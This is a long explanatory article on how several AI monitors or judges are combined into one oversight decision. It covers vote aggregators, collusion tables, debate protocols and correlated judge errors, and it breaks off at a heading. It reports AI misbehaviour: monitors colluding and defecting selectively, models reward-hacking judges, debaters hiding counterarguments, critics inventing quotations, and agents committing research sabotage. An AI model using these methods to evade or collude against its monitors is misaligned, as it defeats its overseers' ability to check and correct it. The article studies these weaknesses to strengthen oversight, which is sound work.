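# The aggregation step as the weak point in oversight by several AI models

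## How several AI outputs become one decision

Oversight by several AI models means checking an AI system's answers or actions with more than one model. Developers use it because AI systems now produce far more than people can read, and any single checking model has blind spots. Two models may argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, a panel of models may score the same answer, or a set of monitors may inspect a payment before it goes through. A monitor is any model, program or person that checks an action and returns a verdict. All these arrangements combine several outputs into one decision. This is the aggregation step, and the formula, model or person that performs it is the aggregator.

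The usual argument for such schemes is that if one model is wrong, the others will probably catch the error. This leaves out the aggregator. If nine monitors reject a fraudulent payment but the program that counts their votes has a fault, the payment can still go through. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations that run many AI agents under common control, warn more generally that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system.

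### Where the outputs meet

In debate, a judge turns the outputs into one decision. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents on a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge can also be a model. In the first experiment, it was an image classifier that saw only a handful of pixels.

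Panels of AI models usually reach a decision by counting votes or averaging scores. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang et al. (2026) did not trust any single model to judge from the record whether an attack on a coding agent had succeeded, so they took the majority verdict of three small language models from different families (Llama, Mistral and Gemma). *RoPoLL* (2026) describes the general form, in which each of N judges returns a list of scores and an aggregation function maps the N lists to one.

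When several monitors review an agent's action, something has to turn their verdicts into a decision about whether to execute it. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a program called a gateway does this. It holds the approval rule and executes the action only when enough signed verdicts satisfy that rule. The rule may count approvals, or average the monitors' suspicion scores and compare the result with a threshold.

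Agents that talk until they agree still need an aggregator, because something has to detect the agreement. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a judge scores the degree of consensus after each round, a statistical stopping rule ends the discussion once the scores are convincing, and a majority vote then decides the answer. The stopping rule can determine the outcome even though it doesn't take into account what the agents say. If they rush to a confident wrong answer, the rule ends the discussion there, which happened in about 1.6% of cases in simulation.

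### Formulas, models and people as aggregators

A fixed formula is predictable. Arguments can't change how it combines the inputs, and anyone who knows the formula can work out how many inputs must change before the result does. But it doesn't account for the reasons behind those inputs. A majority vote, for example, gives the same weight to a judge that found the decisive flaw and to one that skimmed.

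A model that reads the outputs can do better on this point. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single AI investigator looking for a planted flaw in another model succeeded 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many investigators worked in parallel and an outer agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. An aggregator that reads the outputs can also side with a correct minority, as the auditor model in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) is meant to do. But the paper lists risks, including that the auditor may misjudge when the lines of reasoning are very similar or share a subtle error, and that people may trust it too much because its structured procedure looks more reliable than a plain vote. The auditor is also a language model, with the weaknesses of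 the models it reads.

People are the traditional last resort, and how well they do depends heavily on the task. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of people using Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session's requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a product decision to justify, but these caveats don't easily explain the direction of the results. People did better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which reports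 that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage openly, and raised no alarm over two benign ones. That investigator had one question and time to pursue it, unlike a programmer clicking through prompts.

In the Claude Code study, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, and both blocked 137. A rule that stops a command when either objects would have caught 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), while a rule that requires both to object would have caught 137 (13%). Both rules use the same verdicts, so the difference comes entirely from how the verdicts are combined.

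### Finding the decisive step

A decisive step is one whose failure alone is enough to change the final decision. The test is to assume that every other part of the scheme works, let this step return the wrong result, and see whether the decision changes. In a panel of three correct judges, one judge's failure leaves a vote of two to one and the decision stands. A failure in the count changes it. (A single vote can be decisive too, on an item where honest mistakes have already split the panel closely.)

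A shared summary can be as decisive as the judge in a debate or the vote counter in a panel, though its role is less obvious. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of an AI that operates computers. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, and human reviewers start from the result. Raters found 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Reviewers can correct a false alarm by opening the original, but if a summary leaves out the harm, they may never open it. Ordinary classifiers also run and can catch a single harmful request, so the summary is decisive mainly for harm that shows only across many actions, such as a click farm in which each click looks innocent. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, has a similar filter,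 in which judge models score the transcripts and select the most concerning ones for people to read.

A shared prompt can also lead every judge to make the same mistake. The three judges in Yang et al. come from different model families but use the same prompt, so if it defined a successful attack wrongly, all three would apply the wrong definition. In *RoPoLL*, the judges share a scoring rubric and a parser, the program that extracts the numbers from a judge's text. When the parser cannot read a judge's answer, that judge's score becomes zero, so a fault in the parser itself could set every judge's score to zero.

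Anyone who can change settings such as an approval threshold can also change decisions without altering any monitor. Claude Code users can write rules that let whole classes of commands run without asking, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. A broad enough rule would let a command bypass the classifier, so Anthropic suspends such rules while the classifier handles approvals. The gateway, the program that executes the verdict, meets the test for a decisive step most clearly of anything in the system, because it can run a payment that every monitor refused. Zanolini places a compromised gateway outside the study's scope, which is fair for a study of monitors.

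### Triple modular redundancy

Engineers faced this problem long before AI judges existed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, based on lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956, John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One of his answers was to run three copies and take the majority result. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) developed the idea in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* for computers that couldn't be repaired during operation, such as those in space.

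Let each of three identical units work with probability R, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). The sum is

3R² − 2R³.

At R = 0.95 this gives 0.993, so the chance of failure drops from 5% to about 0.7%. At R = 0.5 three units do no better than one, and below that they do worse. At R = 0.4, for example, the result is 0.352.

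So far the voter is perfect. If it works with probability V, the system needs both a correct majority and a working voter, and its reliability is

V(3R² − 2R³).

If V is also 0.95, the result is 0.943, so three units and a voter, all of the same quality, are slightly worse than one unit alone. To break even at R = 0.95, the voter has to reach about 0.957. With a voter below 8/9 (about 0.889), the system cannot outperform a single unit at any value of R.

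Lyons and Vanderkulk could reasonably assume a reliability of 0.999 for a voting circuit because the circuit was tiny compared with the computer it protected. A few lines of code that count votes may deserve the same confidence. But a language model that reads the other models' arguments and picks a winner is as complicated as the models it judges, and nothing in the 1962 analysis justifies assuming that it is equally reliable.

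The way around a weak voter is to have three of them. Each voter receives the outputs of all three units and feeds one unit of the next stage. A faulty voter now spoils one of three parallel lanes, and the vote at the next stage corrects the damage. Since a lane works only if its voter and its unit both do, VR takes the place of R in the original formula:

3(VR)² − 2(VR)³.

If units and voters each have a reliability of 0.95, using three voters gives 0.973, compared with 0.943 for a single voter and 0.95 for one unit alone. But von Neumann showed that if each majority element errs one time in six or more, the result of repeated voting approaches a coin toss, however good the original inputs are. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with a 37% chance of completing its run and voters with a reliability of 0.999. Splitting the computer into 67 modules, with votes between them, raised the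 chance to 95%, and splitting it into 1,000 raised it to 98.8%. Adding more voting points beyond that lowered the chance, because voters can fail too.

Triplicating the voters also leaves three outputs at the last stage, but a payment needs a single yes or no. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine whose final output comes from one component cannot be more reliable than that component. His remedy was to replace each single output with a bundle of many lines carrying the same message. The message is yes if nearly all the lines fire, no if nearly none do, and undecided otherwise. With enough lines and good enough components, the error can be made as small as one likes. But whatever finally acts on the bundle still has to read it as one decision. For an AI oversight scheme, this suggests keeping the last single step simple enough to test exhaustively and leaving difficult judgements to earlier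 stages, where failures can still be corrected.

### A coalition among nine monitors

All of this assumes that failures are accidents. Suppose instead that some of nine monitors collude and always approve a bad action, which goes through if it gets five approvals. Each honest monitor wrongly approves it 20% of the time, independently of the others. The colluders then need only enough honest mistakes to reach five approvals, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. The last column repeats the calculation with a 5% error rate for honest monitors.

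| Colluders | Honest mistakes still needed | Bad action passes (20% honest error) | Bad action passes (5% honest error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 2% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 6% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 15% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 34% | 3% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | none | 100% | 100% |

At 20% honest error, a majority rule loses most of its protection before a fifth monitor defects. Three colluders, a third of the panel, get one in three bad actions approved, and four get two in three. They reach a majority when honest monitors approve bad actions by mistake, which is why the same coalitions get far fewer bad actions approved in the last column. Improving the honest monitors weakens a minority coalition even if nobody identifies its members, though it does nothing against five colluders.

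The approval threshold matters as much as the membership. Requiring six approvals instead of five cuts the success rate of four colluders from 67% to 26%. If someone lowers the threshold to one, the bad action passes 87% of the time even with no colluders. But raising the threshold also means that a good action needs more approvals, so fewer monitors are enough to block it.

### Independent error, shared error and collusion

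The 2% in the first row of the table assumes that the monitors err independently. If all nine run on the same model and make their mistakes on exactly the same actions, the bad action passes 20% of the time, as it would with one monitor. If exactly five monitors erred whenever any did, the majority would be wrong 36% of the time, even though each monitor would still err only 20% of the time. Von Neumann also assumed independent malfunctions, though he called dependent ones a good deal more realistic.

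Reid and colleagues call the AI version monoculture collapse. In their example, five fraud-detection agents all derive from one base model, and fraudsters find wording that this model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The guide separates this from conformity bias, where agents persuade one another of a mistake. Hiding the agents' votes from one another may help against conformity, but it does not fix an error that all five already share. That requires different models or different evidence. The number of judges on a panel does not show how strongly their errors overlap, so the overlap has to be measured.

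Collusion differs from both in that the members choose when to fail. A coalition can vote honestly on every test item and defect on the one payment that matters, so a low error rate in testing doesn't limit the harm the coalition can do. Zanolini makes a related distinction between a fooled monitor, which runs its intended code but returns a wrong verdict, and a compromised one, which may do anything. Counting votes can't distinguish the two. If four monitors approve a fraud and five honest monitors are left, the fraud passes 67% of the time, whether the four are conspiring or have all read the same forged invoice.

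## Debate with a single judge

In a debate with a single judge, two models argue and the judge picks a winner. There are no other votes to overrule a mistaken verdict. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, so the verdict both settles the question and serves as the reward that makes the winner's behaviour more likely next time. If the judge errs in ways that debaters can predict, training will teach them to cause those errors.

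### The game as proposed in 2018

Each model states its answer before the debate begins and is trained to maximise its chance of winning. Both may give the same answer, and neither has to lie, though many later experiments assign one model a true answer and the other a false one. After training, developers need only the opening answer. A false opening answer should lose because the opponent can expose it. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

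Their example of counting primes shows how a weak judge could settle a large question. Suppose one model, Alice, states how many primes there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, names a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about thirty splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

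More generally, a theorem shows that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, a feasible amount of computing) can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only problems in the smaller class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. But the theorem assumes the judge is an algorithm that never errs. In the prime example, if the judge gets the last number wrong, the liar wins, even if both debaters played the previous thirty steps perfectly.

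The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits showed how debaters find a judge's weak spots. The judge, an image classifier, identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When an honest and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the true label won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, and 74.4% otherwise. Debate made errors rarer but also easier to predict, because successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, while the judge's mistakes with random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits. Irving and colleagues suspect that the lies clustered because players could reveal only non-blank pixels, so nobody could prove a digit was not an 8 by showing a gap.

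### Zero-sum rewards and collusion

Zero-sum rewards remove the debaters' motive to cooperate against the judge. If Alice receives r and Bob receives 1 − r, the total is the same whatever the verdict, so no arrangement leaves both better off. If Alice opens with a falsehood that Bob can expose, Bob gives up a win by staying silent. A promise to return the favour in a later debate doesn't change this, because the total over many debates is also fixed. Irving and colleagues argue that treating each debate separately does at least as well as any strategy that uses memory of earlier ones.

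This reasoning covers models that care only about their own side's reward. In practice, developers often train one model to play both sides. Its combined reward is then the same whoever wins, so a model with some goal outside the game could deliberately lose as Bob, letting a falsehood through as Alice, without reducing its total reward. Training still discourages this by rewarding Bob's side for every falsehood it exposes, but it can only reinforce arguments that Bob tries. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this danger exploration hacking, where the debaters avoid certain strong counterarguments so that training never strengthens them. They write that nobody yet knows how to rule it out robustly. They also consider a risk that zero-sum rewards between the debaters do not address: a model standing in for human judges might deliberately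 misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

The protection also disappears if the rules let both sides win. If a critic is rewarded for agreeing with an answer that the judge accepts, it has an incentive to help persuade the judge of a false one.

### Training against a fixed judge

Even debaters that never collude can each exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested how long a judge stays reliable during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The problems had known answers, which the team kept out of the training and used only to see when the judge was wrong.

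With no critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to get the judge's approval instead of solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text that addressed the judging rather than the mathematics. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

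Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak is more useful than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers can't tell when to stop training on tasks without an answer key.

The critic needed a word limit, however. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to fool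 the judge with unfounded objections.

The critic's instructions made little difference to how it behaved after training. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and another told it to attack, but both produced the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour. In a separate test, the team rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side the truth was on, and it learned slowly. The same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones well when the team rewarded it for that alone, so its difficulty was in convincing the judge.

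A weaker judge can still benefit from more debate. When the team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to under fifty words, a critique helped, and a critique followed by a rebuttal helped more. With both, the weakened judge did nearly as well as the normal judge did with only a critique. But the critic often bluffed and made up quotations, and it easily swayed the weakened judge when there was no rebuttal.

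### How far style moves people

Human judges have biases too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive style affects such judges. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and sixteen in which one side used a persuasive style, for 68 in all. The four styles exploited anchoring (the pull of whatever comes first), logical fallacies, jargon and length. The true side used each style in some debates and the false side used it in others, so the design separates the effect of style from the effect of being right.

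Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose which suspect they thought was guilty. On average, the styling moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the styled side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time when it used the style and 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for single styles ran from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant, so the data can't show which style works best, or that any particular one works.

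The figure covers only styled debates that had passed a screening test. Liu and colleagues tried each one on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the styled side and none moved away. Unscreened persuasive writing might have less effect. But a developer's training process also selects whatever wins, over many more attempts. The experiment also never let both sides use a style at once, though training would probably lead to that, since either side gains by adopting one. If the two styles cancelled out, the side arguing for the truth might keep whatever advantage it had without them.

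Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This apparent bias from speaking order is larger than the bias from any style, but it may partly reflect which cases were easier. There were only four stories, and the accuser of the real culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

The 88 participants who correctly named the styled side picked it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Participants who based their written explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, so better judges may simply have been better at noticing style and citing evidence.

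### When a debate informs the judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a mistaken belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single model argued for one statement, which might be the wrong one. The AI judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe beforehand. The p-values are adjusted for multiple comparisons.

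| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.61% | .028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

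The title refers to improvement, and people improved more than most of the models did. After the debate, though, every AI judge in the table except the small Gemma model was still far more accurate than the people, probably because the facts were in its training data. The people also started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Guessing at random after the debate would therefore have raised their accuracy too, so part of the sixteen-point gain may not come from the arguments.

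The opposite results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each amount to about a dozen verdicts out of some 200, and Claude's fall is not significant at the usual threshold. Claude's accuracy fell about as much under consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%, and that fall was significant. This suggests that Claude is easy to talk out of correct answers in general, rather than confused by debate in particular. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges true or false background beliefs, it was GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro that improved significantly, by about seven and ten points, while GPT-5.2 and Claude hardly changed.

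Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reported a more favourable result for AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. They measured macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings, though the gain in one of these fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings.

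Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection against the problem. In the other two pairings, the critic had no real advantage and the judges stopped checking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16–31% once a critic had spoken. Instead, it summarised and treated the critic's claims as testimony. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. The study covered only five pairings, and the two conditions were always both present or both absent, so it can't show which matters more. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics and describes the requirement as a minimum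 level of judge capability.

These results are consistent with each other if debate works by passing evidence to a judge who can check it. The people judging the science debates lacked the facts, so they benefited from hearing them. The models mostly knew the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debate and could be persuaded to abandon correct answers. The readers of the detective stories saw only what the two sides chose to tell them, so they had little evidence to weigh against a persuasive style. Earlier findings also fit this explanation. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported gains from training on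 a similar reading task.

The explanation doesn't account for the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. They began at almost the same accuracy and judged debates generated by the same model, yet one became more accurate and the other less accurate. Perhaps one checked the arguments and the other deferred to them, but Carro and colleagues did not measure that.

### What a safety case would have to show

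A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and hands over a paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The danger is that the agent commits sabotage, for example by reporting false results.

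The argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that point the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because debate training continues.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to unacceptable harm.

The last part of the argument assumes the worst about every error. It holds only if successful sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent could get past the debate from one reset to the next.

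For the second part, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that would follow every possible argument and counterargument to the end and ask a judge about each. No one could run it in practice. A real debate follows a single path and, if the debaters are good enough, should reach the same answer. Debate can therefore fail if it reaches a different answer from the full procedure, or if the full procedure's answer is wrong because its judges made mistakes.

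Random mistakes by judges should average out over many rounds of training, but systematic ones won't, and repeating the debate doesn't remove them. In the sketch, the company debates each finished paper n times and uses it only if it passes every time. If a judge wrongly passes a false paper 10% of the time, independently in each debate, five debates let it through once in 100,000 cases. If the judge has the same blind spot in all five, the paper still gets through 10% of the time. Buhl and colleagues call their argument "not strong with current techniques" and expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

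### Letting the opponent overwrite the judge

Researchers at the institute later proposed a protocol that allows for some systematic error. It assumes that the judge errs with probability at most ε on a question drawn from a probability distribution μ, but no one needs to know which questions the judge gets wrong.

Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule R that marks at most an ε-fraction of questions, measured by μ, as rejected. The debate then proceeds as usual until it needs an answer from the judge. The judge's answer stands unless R has marked the question as rejected, in which case Bob may replace the answer with any other.

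Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If the judge is wrong about ten questions and Alice builds a false case on them, Bob can mark and correct all ten. He can also overwrite correct answers to defeat a true case. If Alice's claim rests on one answer, or if any one of ten would prove it, Bob can overwrite them all and win, but if any one of eleven would prove it, at least one survives. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that no ε-fraction of errors can break. Realistic debaters have limited computing power, so Bob could mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and the researchers are less sure what holds then.

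The protocol depends heavily on the choice of μ. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally face, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions trained debaters actually put to the judge. A judge might be right about 99% of ordinary questions while skilled debaters steer every dispute into the other 1%. If ε is the error rate on ordinary questions, a low ε therefore doesn't rule out constant errors in the debates. Bob could overwrite every answer in them, leaving Alice unable to prove anything. If ε is the error rate on the induced distribution, developers can at least observe that distribution by watching trained debaters. But these questions may be strange, and a low error rate on them is still only an assumption.

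Bob's rule is also too large to write down because it must cover every possible question. The researchers suggest storing it as a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. After Bob sees the question under debate, developers save the copy. They ask Cliff about a sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many, restoring him to the saved state each time so that he can't adapt. During the debate, Cliff decides which of the judge's answers Bob may change. The drawback is that Cliff must have worked out a good set of rejections before the arguments begin.

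A commenter asked how to set ε when many questions have no known answer to compare the judge with. One of the researchers replied that larger expert teams with more time can sometimes give better answers. If μ is known, developers can compare the judge with these teams on a sample of questions to get some idea of ε. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, and then lower it a little. The researcher admitted that this "isn't amazing". The result is the most error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, and the judge may err more often than that.

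The same discussion produced an example in which a perfect judge doesn't help. The judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and Alice argues that a particular program does. The judge's answers that bear on this program concern only a tiny share of all programs, so Bob can reject every one of them if he chooses his rule after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the judge. The same could happen with questions in narrow specialist fields, because most of the relevant evidence falls within Bob's allowance.

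### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. Around 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions, and identified what became known as the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater could find without an infeasible amount of computation, though both may know it exists. In the example about primes, a false total always had a false half that Bob could point to. With an obfuscated argument, Bob knows that one of a hundred steps must be wrong but can't say which. Under ordinary rules he loses or at best draws, so Alice can succeed by dishonestly making such an argument.

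In prover-estimator debate, which Buhl and colleagues use as their main example, Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. If he gives each of a hundred independent claims a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. To overturn that, Alice has to show that particular estimates are too low. If her argument is sound and she understands it, she can defend any claim that Bob doubts. If it has a flaw that she can't locate either, she has no good way to choose which estimates to attack. The rewards are designed to make obfuscation a losing strategy, and Bob should need only moderately more computing power than Alice (formally, a polynomial factor more).

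If Bob raises each estimate from 99% to 99.9%, a difference he could hardly detect, the probability of the conclusion jumps from 37% to 90%. The method therefore needs stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates barely change the conclusion. On unstable questions the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but may make it useless for much real research. The protocol also doesn't penalize Alice for using a word in different senses in different claims. Cross-examination, an older variant of debate, does catch this, and Buhl and colleagues hope that someone can combine the two.

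In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to debate under the protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge. Carro and colleagues tested this with people and models. For people, they combined individual answers into group votes after the experiment. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.06% before the debate to 62.50% after it, and that of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.83% to 65.28%. Both gains were significant, although 62.50% is only about five points above the accuracy of the single human judge. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

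The AI judges sat in panels of three or seven. Some members of each panel were given true background beliefs and the others false ones, with a majority of one. Each debate went to one panel with a correct majority and another with an incorrect majority, so accuracy near 50% mostly results from this design. In panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring three copies to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 48.96% to 44.04%. In discussions without that requirement, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 25.8% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time.

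Mixed panels did better. Seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.26% to 64.29% through discussion, and incorrect minorities changed their answers more often than correct ones. The mixed judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. Carro and colleagues did not try simple voting with mixed panels.

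All these panels judged debaters whose behaviour was fixed. Training debaters to win over a panel would push them to exploit errors that most of its members share, as the critic in the mathematics experiment exploited its judge's bias towards length. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts for every reward, but all eight came from the same model, so averaging reduced random variation without removing that bias.

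## A panel of nine AI judges with correlated errors

A panel of different models can outvote a bias that only one of them has. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter picks the correct one with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the right decision less likely, so a single voter does best.

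If each voter is right 68% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 76% of the time, a vote of nine 87%, and a vote of 99 more than 99.9%. All of this improvement depends on the voters making independent errors, which language models may not do because they often share training data and methods.

### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a panel of AI judges falls short of independence. The nine judges came from seven model families, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

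The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or neither. For example, a judge might decide whether "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies that he is performing for an audience. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use these three labels. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. By that standard, individual judges were right on 64% to 72% of the MNLI items.

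### The effective number of votes

For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then calculated the correlation between the records of each pair of judges. This correlation, φ, is 0 if two judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average over all pairs on MNLI was 0.391.

To turn this into a number of votes, suppose that each of k judges has an error record with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation φ. The number of judges who err on an item then has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ². Dividing that number by k gives the share of the panel that errs, with variance

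σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

For n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the effective number of votes, n, is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise n above about 2.6. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four add only 0.22.

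Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, came close to testing that ceiling. They ran 32 judges on items from the same three datasets and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Two other definitions, which compare the panel's spread of answers with the spread among people, gave 2.3 to 3.8 and 4.2 to 6.5 for the same panels. The figure depends on the definition, but all three definitions give results far below 32.

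Changing the prompts didn't help much either. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the answers, the nine judges still provided 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. The correlation also didn't come mainly from models of the same family. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belong to different families.

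### How much accuracy the panel lost

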